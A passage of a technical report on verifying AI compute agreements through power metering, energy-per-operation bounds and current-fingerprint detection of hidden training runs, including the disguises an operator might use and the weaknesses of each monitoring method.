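On its own, this ceiling excludes very little. An A100 draws about 400 watts at its power limit, according to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings from GPUs that serve language models. In an hour, it uses 1.44 million joules at that rate. The most energy-efficient operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100 use about 0.51 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Even after subtracting 60 watts of idle power, the remaining energy is enough for about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these operations. At its peak 8-bit rate, an A100 can do only about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so the energy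 reading excludes nothing that the chip's speed didn't already exclude. To learn more, the verifier has to compare the reading with the energy that the declared work should have used.

Even an untampered meter misses any electricity that bypasses it. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the readings with the cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off. They also note that a few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would then have to estimate and subtract the power used by the CPUs, network switches and cooling. Metering each accelerator avoids most of this subtraction, but it may require a device between every chip and its power supply.

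Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter. Random errors would average out over a long recording. A meter that always read 2 per cent low would be a bigger problem, because a longer recording would not correct the error.

### The physical limit and the measured floor

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computation uses. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic circuits erase information constantly. For example, a circuit that adds 2 and 3 outputs 5, but the inputs can't be recovered from the 5 alone because 1 and 4 give the same sum.

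The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is much too low to help a verifier. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load. Even if each operation erased 10,000 bits, the limit would allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at that power, over 20,000 times what an H100 can do. A computer could in principle use even less energy with reversible logic, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards.

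Conventional chips have a higher minimum energy per operation because they have to switch transistors reliably and charge the wires between them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up the energy needed for both in CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. Their central estimate of the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 reaches about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a roughly 200-fold improvement, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. They excluded reversible logic because it would require a very different kind of chip.

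A 16-bit operation uses about 0.7 picojoules on an H100 at full speed and could eventually use about 0.0034. A verifier that assumed the lower figure would have to allow for about 200 times as much hidden work, so it needs a minimum energy per operation measured on the kind of chip in the data centre. That minimum applies only to that kind of chip as people currently know how to use it. A better chip, or a better program on the same chip, could use less energy per operation.

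### What determines the energy per operation

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, because each switch charges or discharges some wires and transistors. Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard formula for the power of a chip:

P = αCV²f + P₀

C is the total capacitance of the circuits, which determines how much charge they hold at a given voltage. α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency. P₀ is the overhead power drawn even when the chip isn't computing, such as leakage through the transistors and the power for cooling.

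If the chip completes N operations per clock cycle, its rate of operations is F = Nf. Replacing f with F/N gives:

P = rF + P₀, where r = αCV²/N

The energy per operation is r. The clock frequency has cancelled out, so at a fixed voltage an operation uses the same energy at any frequency. But a faster clock needs a higher voltage. On current GPUs the user chooses the frequency and the hardware adjusts the voltage to suit, as *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains. *GreenLLM* (2025) treats voltage as roughly proportional to frequency, and under that approximation the switching energy per operation rises with the square of the frequency.

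Slowing the chip down saves energy only up to a point, because a slower chip draws its overhead power for longer. The total energy for a job therefore tends to be lowest at an intermediate speed. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, H100s used the least energy per token at around 1,200 megahertz.

The meter measures P but not r or F, and the operator can change r in several ways. To find out how much r can vary, Kimpson and colleagues repeatedly multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³ (about 17 billion) operations, so they could divide the energy used by a known number of operations. They tested every combination of five number formats, six patterns of data and two places to store the data.

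The number format made the largest difference, about 13.5-fold between 32-bit numbers and 8-bit integers. Circuits for longer numbers are larger and have more parts to switch.

The data changed the energy use by a factor of 1.88. Matrices full of zeros took the least energy, because hardly any bits changed from one step to the next. A checkerboard of two patterns with opposite bits took the most, because every input bit flipped at every step. Ordinary random numbers took nearly as much. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that Bhalachandra and colleagues had found a similar effect on an A100, where random values drew 67 per cent more power than fixed ones and ran about 4 per cent slower. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra and colleagues attribute the effect less to the values themselves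 than to how much they change from one row or column to the next.

Where the accelerator kept the data made only a 4 per cent difference. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices uses each number 2,048 times, which spreads out the energy needed to fetch it from memory. Programs that reuse their data less would show a larger effect, because fetching takes a lot of energy. Ho and colleagues put it at about 5 picojoules per bit, or 80 for a 16-bit number, far more than a 16-bit multiplication uses on an A100. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, allowing a GPU to serve up to 256 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72. Part of the saving presumably comes from reading the model's weights once for many requests.

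Kimpson and colleagues could not measure the effect of voltage, because the computing service they used didn't let them set the clock. They assume the voltage can vary by about 10 per cent either way, which would change the energy per operation by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

Even apart from voltage, the measured energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers with the most energy-intensive data. The same amount of energy could therefore support one trillion operations or about 25 trillion, depending on the number format and the data.

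### How much hidden work a meter can miss

Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as β, the largest amount of hidden work the meter cannot exclude, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. They assume the declared work ran.

Suppose the operator declares C_dec operations. The verifier knows only that each of them cost between r_lo and r_hi. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it has to accept any reading up to r_hi × C_dec plus the highest plausible overhead. A cheater can run the declared work at the lowest cost, keep the overhead low, and spend the energy it saves on hidden operations that cost r_cov each:

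hidden operations ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔE₀] ÷ r_cov

ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy. Dividing by the chip's capacity over the same period gives the limit that energy sets:

energy limit = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔP₀/(r_cov × F_max)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, ΔP₀ is the range of the overhead in watts, and F_max is the chip's peak rate in the declared format.

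The hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, at most (1 − h)γ of it will fit. Since hidden work must satisfy both limits, β is the smaller of the two:

β(h) = min[h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔP₀/(r_cov × F_max), (1 − h)γ]

The A100 estimate assumes the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The overhead depends on what the chip did beforehand. A cold A100 drew 62.9 watts, and one that had just finished heavy work drew 96.2 watts. Allowing 5 per cent for meter error widens this range to 41.2 watts.

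To find r_cov, they ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window and added increasing amounts of 8-bit multiplication by zeros. Each extra operation used 0.53 picojoules, and they took the lower confidence limit of 0.51. This is less than the average energy per operation, because the chip draws its idle power anyway and an extra operation doesn't add to it. The published peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, so γ = 2. The formula then works out as follows:

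- uncertainty about the declared work: (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14
- uncertainty about the overhead: 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26
- result: β(h) = min[2.14h + 0.26, 2(1 − h)]

| Declared work, as a share of capacity (h) | Limit set by energy | Limit set by time on the chip | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
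| 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case is 1.16, when the declared work uses about 42 per cent of capacity. In an hour, the operator could then declare 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and hide about 1.3 × 10¹⁸, nearly three times as many. The hidden work exceeds the chip's full 16-bit capacity because it uses the faster 8-bit format. If the verifier were sure that the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, as large training runs usually do, the worst case would fall to 0.66.

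The table also shows that a meter is most useful when the operator says a chip stood idle, because energy is then what limits hidden work. In the earlier example of 1,000 A100s with 360,000 unexplained chip-hours, a meter on each idle chip would limit hidden work to about a quarter of that chip's capacity, whereas without the meter the operator could have used all of it. When verified work fills the whole period, β is zero because a cheater has plenty of energy to spare but no time on the chip. Compute accounting establishes this without the meter.

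The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound. It assumes that the cheater can minimize the energy used by the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all at once, which a real chip may not allow. It also uses published peak rates. Kimpson and colleagues get 0.91 when they use the speeds their own programs reached.

Another experiment measured how much computation a real program could hide. It compared honest runs with cheating runs that did the same declared work plus some hidden work and used about the same total energy. The largest hidden load that passed the energy test was 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for a verifier that has only the meter and a confirmed number format is therefore between 41 and 116 per cent of capacity. Even 41 per cent is too much for an agreement that depends on finding a modest amount of hidden training.

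These results are for one chip. If every accelerator had its own meter and declaration, the verifier could add up the worst cases. With one meter for many accelerators, the operator can also choose how to divide the declared work among them. Kimpson and colleagues leave the formula for that case open.

### What further assumptions gain

Re-execution could reduce the largest uncertainty, which is how much energy the declared work uses. A verifier that re-runs the work on its own hardware uses the actual data and can measure the energy the operations use. The range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules then shrinks to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. With an assumed difference of 0.05 picojoules, β falls from 1.16 to 0.34.

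That assumption is reasonable if both sides use the same model of chip. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed within 2 to 3 per cent. Other chips may be less uniform. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports notable differences between individual H100s and H200s under various power limits. A rival state may also have to re-execute the work on a different make of accelerator. If the difference in energy use were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

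However, even re-executing all the work barely improves the verifier's estimate unless the verifier also knows the clock speed at which the operator originally ran it. The clock speed determines the voltage, and the energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage. Suppose the verifier re-runs the work at a high clock speed and measures 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the operator ran it at a lower speed, the original run could have used as little as 1.46 picojoules per operation, given the assumed factor of 1.5. The uncertainty is then 0.73 picojoules instead of 0.05, and the formula gives a β of about 1.

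The verifier could conceivably learn the clock speed in three ways. The accelerator could report it in a signed statement, the data centre could lock all its clocks, or an antenna beside the rack could detect it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none is ready to use. The signed statement would also bring back the need to trust the accelerator. An antenna fits better with a separate monitor, but the verifier would still need a reliable table of which voltage goes with which frequency.

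The next reduction in β comes from assuming that the cheater wants to do useful work. Multiplying zeros takes little energy but is useless, so nobody would hide it for its own sake. Kimpson and colleagues measured a more realistic workload, one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, converted mostly to 8-bit arithmetic and processing real text. Each extra operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. If all hidden work uses that much energy per operation, β falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

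They present this as a case study and say that other useful work may use less energy per operation, and their data suggest that it could. The 16-bit matrix multiplication that used the most energy took 2.19 picojoules per operation, even with a share of the idle power included. A layer that runs mostly in 8-bit arithmetic should be able to use less than 2.53 picojoules. Its energy use probably reflects the attention calculation, which still used 16-bit numbers, and the extra steps that 8-bit arithmetic needs. A state that wanted to hide its work would have a strong reason to write a more efficient program. If that program used 1 picojoule per operation, β would be about 0.18 instead of 0.071.

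The last step is to narrow the range of possible overhead. A chip that works throughout the period can't also have the low idle power of a cold chip, so the range shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and β falls to 0.059. A trusted measurement of the overhead could then halve β to 0.030.

If every assumption holds, the meter would limit hidden work to about 6 per cent of capacity. This limit would be useful, but it depends on observing the clock, having similar hardware on both sides and correctly guessing how efficient the hidden program is. The figure does not apply if the operator controls its own clocks and writes an efficient program.

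### Counting the declared operations

The formula takes the number of declared operations as known, but a declaration may leave out the operations that a training program uses to recompute values. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An honest operator's energy use would look much too high if the verifier compared it with the smaller number. If the verifier always allows for the larger number, an operator that doesn't recompute anything has energy left for 5 × 10²⁴ hidden operations.

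Baker and colleagues would have the rules limit recalculation. The rules could also forbid it entirely, but this would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no recalculation, so the problem mainly affects declared training.

Baker and colleagues also consider having the verifier use the readings to estimate, for each kind of work, how many operations the measured energy could have powered if the operator ran its chips efficiently. This would give a list of alternatives, such as a certain amount of training or a certain amount of inference, and the operator would have to produce verified results for one item on the list. They think the errors could be small for any given kind of work.

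An operator with several servers could exploit the range of workloads that each server's energy use allows. Suppose server 1 used enough energy for 100 units of training or 200 of inference, while server 2 used enough for 200 of training or 100 of inference. The operator shows the verifier 100 units of training from server 1 and 100 of inference from server 2, but server 1 actually did 200 units of inference and server 2 did 200 of training, so half the work stays hidden. The remedy would be to require the operator to allocate work efficiently across all its servers together, which an honest operator would normally want to do anyway.

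The assumption of efficiency does not always hold, because some honest operators deliberately run their chips less efficiently, for instance to answer customers faster. The weather can also affect efficiency slightly. During the training of Llama 3, Meta noticed that throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

### Whether training can hide its extra energy

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* makes a stronger claim for energy. Training should take about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens because of the backward pass. The paper argues that an operator could spread this energy out over time or do less training, but could not make the two use the same amount without giving up the weight updates.

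The claim is about right for a fixed number of tokens and otherwise identical conditions. But a power meter doesn't count tokens, so an operator that trains on a million tokens could say that it ran inference on three million. To catch this lie, the verifier has to check the declared inference, for example by re-executing some of it.

Conditions are also unlikely to be identical. A threefold difference is small compared with the 17-fold to 72-fold change in energy per token that *LLM-PowerTrace* found when GPUs served more requests at once. An operator could explain high energy use per token by reporting that it had served few requests at a time. The classifier's accuracy also fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when an operator who knew how it worked used unfamiliar disguises, which suggests that the extra energy is not enough to identify training.

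Training needs a minimum amount of energy. The lowest energy use that Kimpson and colleagues measured was about 0.76 picojoules per extra 16-bit operation. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations on A100s would use at least 21 gigawatt-hours, and real data would push the figure higher. The operator can't hide this energy from an accurate meter that covers the whole supply. It can only attribute the energy to something else, such as declared work that actually used less.

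Energy measurements are more useful against large violations than small ones. To hide a large run, an operator would need to declare a lot of other work to account for the energy, and the verifier could examine that work. A small training job could fit within the ordinary uncertainty about how much energy the declared work used.

### Measuring the floor on a distrusted chip

All the A100 measurements came from an energy counter on the chip itself. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on chips of the A100's generation, so Kimpson and colleagues used the 5 per cent tolerance given in the documentation for much older chips. This was reasonable in a laboratory, where nobody was trying to mislead them, but in a dispute between rival states the maker of the counter may be one of the parties suspected of deception.

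The verifier could replace the counter with its own meter. It would put an accelerator on a test bench and run programs with a known number of operations while measuring the current in the supply cables. The reading would no longer depend on the chip to report accurately, but an external meter also picks up losses in the power-conversion equipment, which makes the overhead less certain.

The measured minimum energy per operation would still depend on how the chip behaved during the test. If the verifier finds an operation that uses 0.51 picojoules, the true floor is 0.51 or lower, and further tests can't prove that no operation uses less. With a chip from a trusted maker, the verifier can rely on the documented formats and on engineers' knowledge of the design. A distrusted maker might have added an undocumented format that is more efficient, or a lower voltage setting that only a secret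 command unlocks. (Even for the A100, the study tested nothing narrower than 8-bit numbers.) A hardware trojan could also waste power in spare circuits during every test and stop when the operator supplied a trigger. The meter would correctly record the wasted power, so the verifier would calculate a floor that was too high.

An error in the floor carries over almost directly to the hidden work, because the formula divides by r_cov. If hidden operations use half as much energy as the verifier believes, the most favourable β doubles from 0.059 to about 0.12. The worst case rises less, from 1.16 to about 1.5, because the hidden work must also fit into the available time. This time limit relies on the published peak rate, which the maker could also have understated.

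A large secret advantage in energy efficiency across all kinds of work would be hard to achieve. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years, so halving the floor would take a lead of several years over the rest of the industry. A hidden circuit for one narrow number format might need no such lead. The verifier could avoid the question by using the estimated limit for CMOS chips as its floor, but the uncertainty about the overhead alone would then allow hidden work equal to 38 times the chip's capacity. The meter would therefore add no constraint beyond the chip's speed.

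Baker and colleagues suggest running the declared work on similar hardware to learn how much power it should draw, but they warn that this hardware may also contain a backdoor. The verifier might take chips apart to find their real speed, and this could also help it roughly estimate the minimum energy an operation needs. The estimate would not depend on the chip's behaviour, because the energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance and the voltage. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of a given length of wire on a chip has barely changed in over a decade. But the verifier would have to know which circuits an operation uses and the lowest voltage at which they work, and both are hard to establish for such a complex chip.

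With a separate meter, the verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator's own energy readings, but it still has to trust the accelerator in part. To convert measured energy into a limit on operations, the verifier needs a minimum energy per operation. If it distrusts the chip's maker, it has no independent way to establish a minimum that is both reliable and high enough to be useful.

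## Recognising the kind of work from power, heat and electromagnetic emissions

A monitor on the supply cable can record more than total energy. The current rises and falls as the accelerator moves from one operation to the next, and different kinds of work produce different patterns. A fingerprint is a physical pattern, such as the shape of this current, that is characteristic of one kind of work. (Many papers say "signature", which is easy to confuse with the cryptographic kind.)

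Total energy is evidence of how much work ran, while a fingerprint is evidence of what kind of work it was. Training and a longer stretch of inference can use the same energy but should produce different patterns. To use a fingerprint, the verifier needs to know what pattern each kind of work produces on the operator's accelerators, but not the least energy an operation can take.

Baker and colleagues suggest using fingerprints in compute accounting. The verifier would count each accelerator's active hours and accept only those whose fingerprint fits the verified declared work. They worry that an operator might undermine the count by condensing declared work into fewer chip-hours without changing its fingerprint.

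### Why training shows in the current

Each training step includes an optimiser update, which inference lacks. During the update, the arithmetic units have to wait for memory, so the current dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip is the most useful feature for recognising training.

Almost all the measured variation in current was slower than 20,000 cycles a second (20 kilohertz), although the chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. Capacitors and voltage converters on the board presumably smooth out the faster changes. Variation above 20 kilohertz made up about 1.5 per cent of the total during the optimiser update and less than half a per cent during the forward and backward passes and inference. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz.

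### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable and senses the magnetic field of a changing current. Fitting it does not require cutting the cable. Such coils cannot sense a steady current, and theirs responded only to changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it could record the shape of the current but not the total energy.

The dataset contains 930 five-second recordings, taken at about ten million readings a second. Seventeen open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, were each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training, which gave 680 recordings. The other 250 were of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, multiplying matrices and sitting idle.

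From each recording they calculated 30 quantities, including the share of the variation in each frequency range and how regularly the current repeated. None depended on the absolute size of the current. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, used these quantities to classify the work as AI or not. A second forest classified the AI work as training or inference. On models new to both forests, the pair was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training".

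The inference recordings contained only forward passes over whole blocks of text, with the same batch size as in training. This made the test harder in one way, because the two classes differed in little except the task. But the recordings left out the word-by-word generation of replies, which takes up much of a chatbot service's time.

### Training in disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four classes of disguise on all seventeen models, which gave another 680 recordings. They trained the classifier on three of the classes and tested it on the fourth, to simulate a verifier meeting a new kind of disguise. The ranges below are 95 per cent intervals across the models.

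| Class of disguise | Training detected by a classifier that has seen no disguises | Training detected by a classifier that has seen the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

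Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so its optimiser updates are short. In the diluted version, the update took up about 1 per cent of the five-second recording. The classifier's 30 quantities describe the whole recording, so such a short event hardly changes them.

The added rule looks for the event itself. It compares the weakest 20 milliseconds of the signal with the signal's usual strength:

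dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

During forward and backward passes the signal is fairly flat, so the depth is close to zero. In the disguised recordings the depth was typically about 0.68, meaning the signal fell to about a third of its usual strength. An idle chip also produces a dip, so the rule checks that most of the remaining variation is below 10 kilohertz, as it is in an optimiser update. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule relabelled none of their genuine inference or non-AI recordings. On recordings they kept out of this calibration, the rule added some false alarms.

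Disguising the training cut the number of tokens processed per second by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the whole model, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Low-rank adaptation also limits which weights can change. An operator might accept that limit when adapting an existing model, but it would be a serious handicap in building a new one.

These figures are for four disguises that two researchers devised, and Gargiulo and Kulp do not present them as a full test against an adversary. When the classifier had been trained on every disguise but not on the particular model, it detected at least 86 per cent of the hardest class without the added rule. Its main weakness was therefore unfamiliar disguises, which a state could develop in private. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which uses the chip's own readings,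 had a similar weakness.

### Recording only the declared work

A verifier can avoid having to anticipate disguises by learning what the declared work looks like and treating everything else as suspicious. Hidden training then has to resemble that particular work, which is harder than looking unlike training. Scher and Thiergart described this approach, and Kimpson tested it on an H200 with a similar coil. (*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also models a single class of work, using telemetry from one GPU.)

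Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the accelerator ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. Reading a prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, while memory bandwidth limits how fast the model generates replies, so the two produce different current patterns. The hidden training was disguised using five classes of methods, such as alternating it with declared inference or running both at once.

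The detector was an isolation forest, which builds many trees that repeatedly split recordings of declared work at random. An unusual recording takes only a few splits to separate from the rest, so it gets a high score. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of five-second windows exceed in a separate recording of declared work. The monitor scores a new window every second and starts an alarm when three of five successive windows are above the threshold.

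The detector flagged every window of training that ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9 per cent of windows in each of the other classes. Kimpson then ran it continuously on recordings from another day, which had 188 usable episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden between stretches of declared inference. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and Kimpson counted these as detections only where the detector rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

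The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but almost all of that time was idle. Only about 28 minutes was declared inference, which is too short to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 28 minutes, the true rate during inference could still be as high as about six an hour. The test day also included no declared reading of prompts.

The margin between permitted and hidden work was thin. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings that set the threshold, the threshold rose as high as 0.641. None of the disguises was designed to evade this detector, and none used diluted low-rank adaptation. The results therefore do not show that this method would beat a classifier on the hardest known case.

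An alarm here means the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time that the accelerator ran undeclared non-AI programs. It also flagged runs that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. This approach suits an agreement that requires the operator to declare everything, though an honest operator could set off alarms by changing its software.

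A comparison with the earlier classifiers shows why a verifier might accept that burden. Kimpson rebuilt them from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to the new data. The classifier trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs of training alongside inference, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The classifier trained without them made that mistake in only 2.4 per cent of windows, but it missed one of the three hidden runs entirely. The measuring equipment differed, and the rebuilt classifiers were slightly less accurate than the originals even on the original data. Still, a verifier could not have known in advance which error to expect.

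### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on two recordings of declared work, one to train the detector and one to set its threshold. The operator controls the accelerator while the verifier makes both recordings.

Kimpson damaged the recordings to see what would happen. In one test, both recordings contained only the generation of replies. The monitor was then in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the accelerator was idle, even though idling was declared. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, meaning that the monitor is useless but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

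In another test, the detector still learned only from the generation of replies, but the recording used to set its threshold also included idling. Idling was unfamiliar to the detector and scored high, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training always scored below that, so the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It raised no alarms on declared work either, so its output looked the same as that of a working monitor with nothing to report.

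An operator could cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records the data used to set up the detector. If the verifier allows 5 per cent of the windows in the threshold recording to exceed the threshold, and training makes up 5 per cent of that recording, the threshold rises into the range of scores for training. In Kimpson's data, adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording was enough to hide the run that most resembled declared work. When ordinary training made up 7 per cent of the recording from which the detector learns, the detector stopped flagging another run of the same kind but still caught low-rank adaptation.

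The verifier can test the monitor with a positive control, meaning work the verifier knows to be training. The monitor blinded by idling flagged only 0.17 per cent of such training, so one control run would expose the fault. But after the 90 seconds of contamination, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training, so using ordinary training as the control would not expose that fault. The control would have to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work does. To design one, the verifier would have to think of good disguises, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

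Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they verify warheads. In the template method, they measure the radiation from a reference warhead and compare later items with that measurement. They can't open the reference warhead, because its design is secret. If the owner supplied a fake, other fakes would match it, and the real warheads could stay in storage. Kimpson likens a reference recording to the template and points out that the hard part is therefore to show that the template is authentic.

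Re-execution cannot rule out that other work ran during the recording, so the verifier would have to watch the recording closely or control the software itself. Baker and colleagues suggest making the reference on the verifier's own hardware, where the operator could not contaminate it, but the fingerprint would then have to carry over from the verifier's chip to the operator's.

A good reference also takes time to collect. Kimpson made one from ten windows spread over four minutes of a single run. That reference wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the rest of the run and 29 per cent of the same work on other days. The full reference, which covered several sessions, flagged only 0.6 per cent of reply generation on the test day.

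### One meter for a whole building

A large training run also repeats its cycle of computing and communication about once a second. A verifier might recognise this rhythm in a whole facility's power supply, without a probe on each accelerator.

Having more accelerators in a building can make the kind of work easier to recognise from their combined power draw. If 10,000 accelerators rise and fall together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one. If they vary independently, as they roughly do when serving separate customers, the variations partly cancel and the total swing is only about 100 times that of one, because 100 is the square root of 10,000.

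*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests this idea on simulated data, because operators keep facility measurements private. Its model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of the electricity grid. In this model, the accelerators compute for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and their power falls by about 30 per cent while they communicate. This repeated drop should make training stand out at a frequency near 1 hertz.

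The frequency drifts, however. Every step waits for the slowest accelerator, and one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of training runs with no drift, but only 23 per cent when the frequency wandered by about 0.4 hertz. The paper therefore borrows a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping segments and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each segment. It then looks for the best path through the segments:

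score = (total contrast along the path − frequency steps taken) ÷ number of segments

A path can follow a drifting peak, but it loses a point for every 1/16 hertz it moves. Random fluctuations rarely produce a high score, because no slowly moving path can follow them for long. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this tracker detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training.

Detecting the cycle requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32 per cent, because the highs and lows of a one-second cycle average out. Meters already in data centres may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes racks whose power supplies report one-second averages every few seconds. A faster meter might also detect fluctuations within the computing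 phase, which can occur at 5 to 30 hertz according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated eight classes of disguise, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid most five-minute windows. One version hid up to 73 per cent of them. It made the model learn less from each token, though it didn't slow the chips. In experiments on a model with 30 million weights, the operator needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, or about 81 per cent more after retuning the training method. Nobody knows whether the extra computation would be proportionally as large for a frontier model.

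The verifier can also watch for longer than five minutes. The paper converts each window into a factor that measures the evidence for training, and multiplies the factors:

factor = 1 ÷ (2√p)

Here p is roughly the fraction of training-free windows that score at least as high. A window with p = 0.01 has a factor of 5, and an ordinary one with p = 0.5 has a factor of about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the running product of these factors passes 1,000, which limits the chance of ever accusing an innocent facility to about one in a thousand. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough. After a day, this test had caught 87 per cent of the runs that used the best disguise. Most of the others would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched, because the evidence against them didn't grow on average.

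Sources other than training can also produce the kind of repeating pattern that the tracker detects. Large batches of inference can alternate between computing and moving data, and an A100's power-management circuits produced an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever its workload varied. A verifier could list the frequencies that each building's equipment produces, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. But an operator that knew the list could disguise its training by making it repeat at one of the listed frequencies.

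If the agreement permits small training runs, the tracker will detect those too. It cannot measure a run's size, and the energy ceiling gives only a weak indication of it.

### Power smoothing

Some operators will flatten their power use for reasons unrelated to verification. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) warns that synchronised training can excite the grid's natural frequencies and threaten its stability. It proposes a battery combined with a supercapacitor and tests the design in simulation. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes several layers of equipment, with capacitors or batteries close to the racks to absorb the sharpest changes and central batteries to balance the load of more machines over longer periods. According to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), some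 smaller forms of storage have too little capacity to smooth the load alone at sites that use hundreds of megawatts.

A large enough energy store could discharge while the accelerators compute and recharge while they communicate, so a meter at the building's entrance would record a flat line. This would not slow training, but the operator would pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost in every cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* suggests putting a meter between the store and the accelerators, where the power swings would still be measurable. A meter on the store would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the stores are inside the racks, the meters have to be there too.

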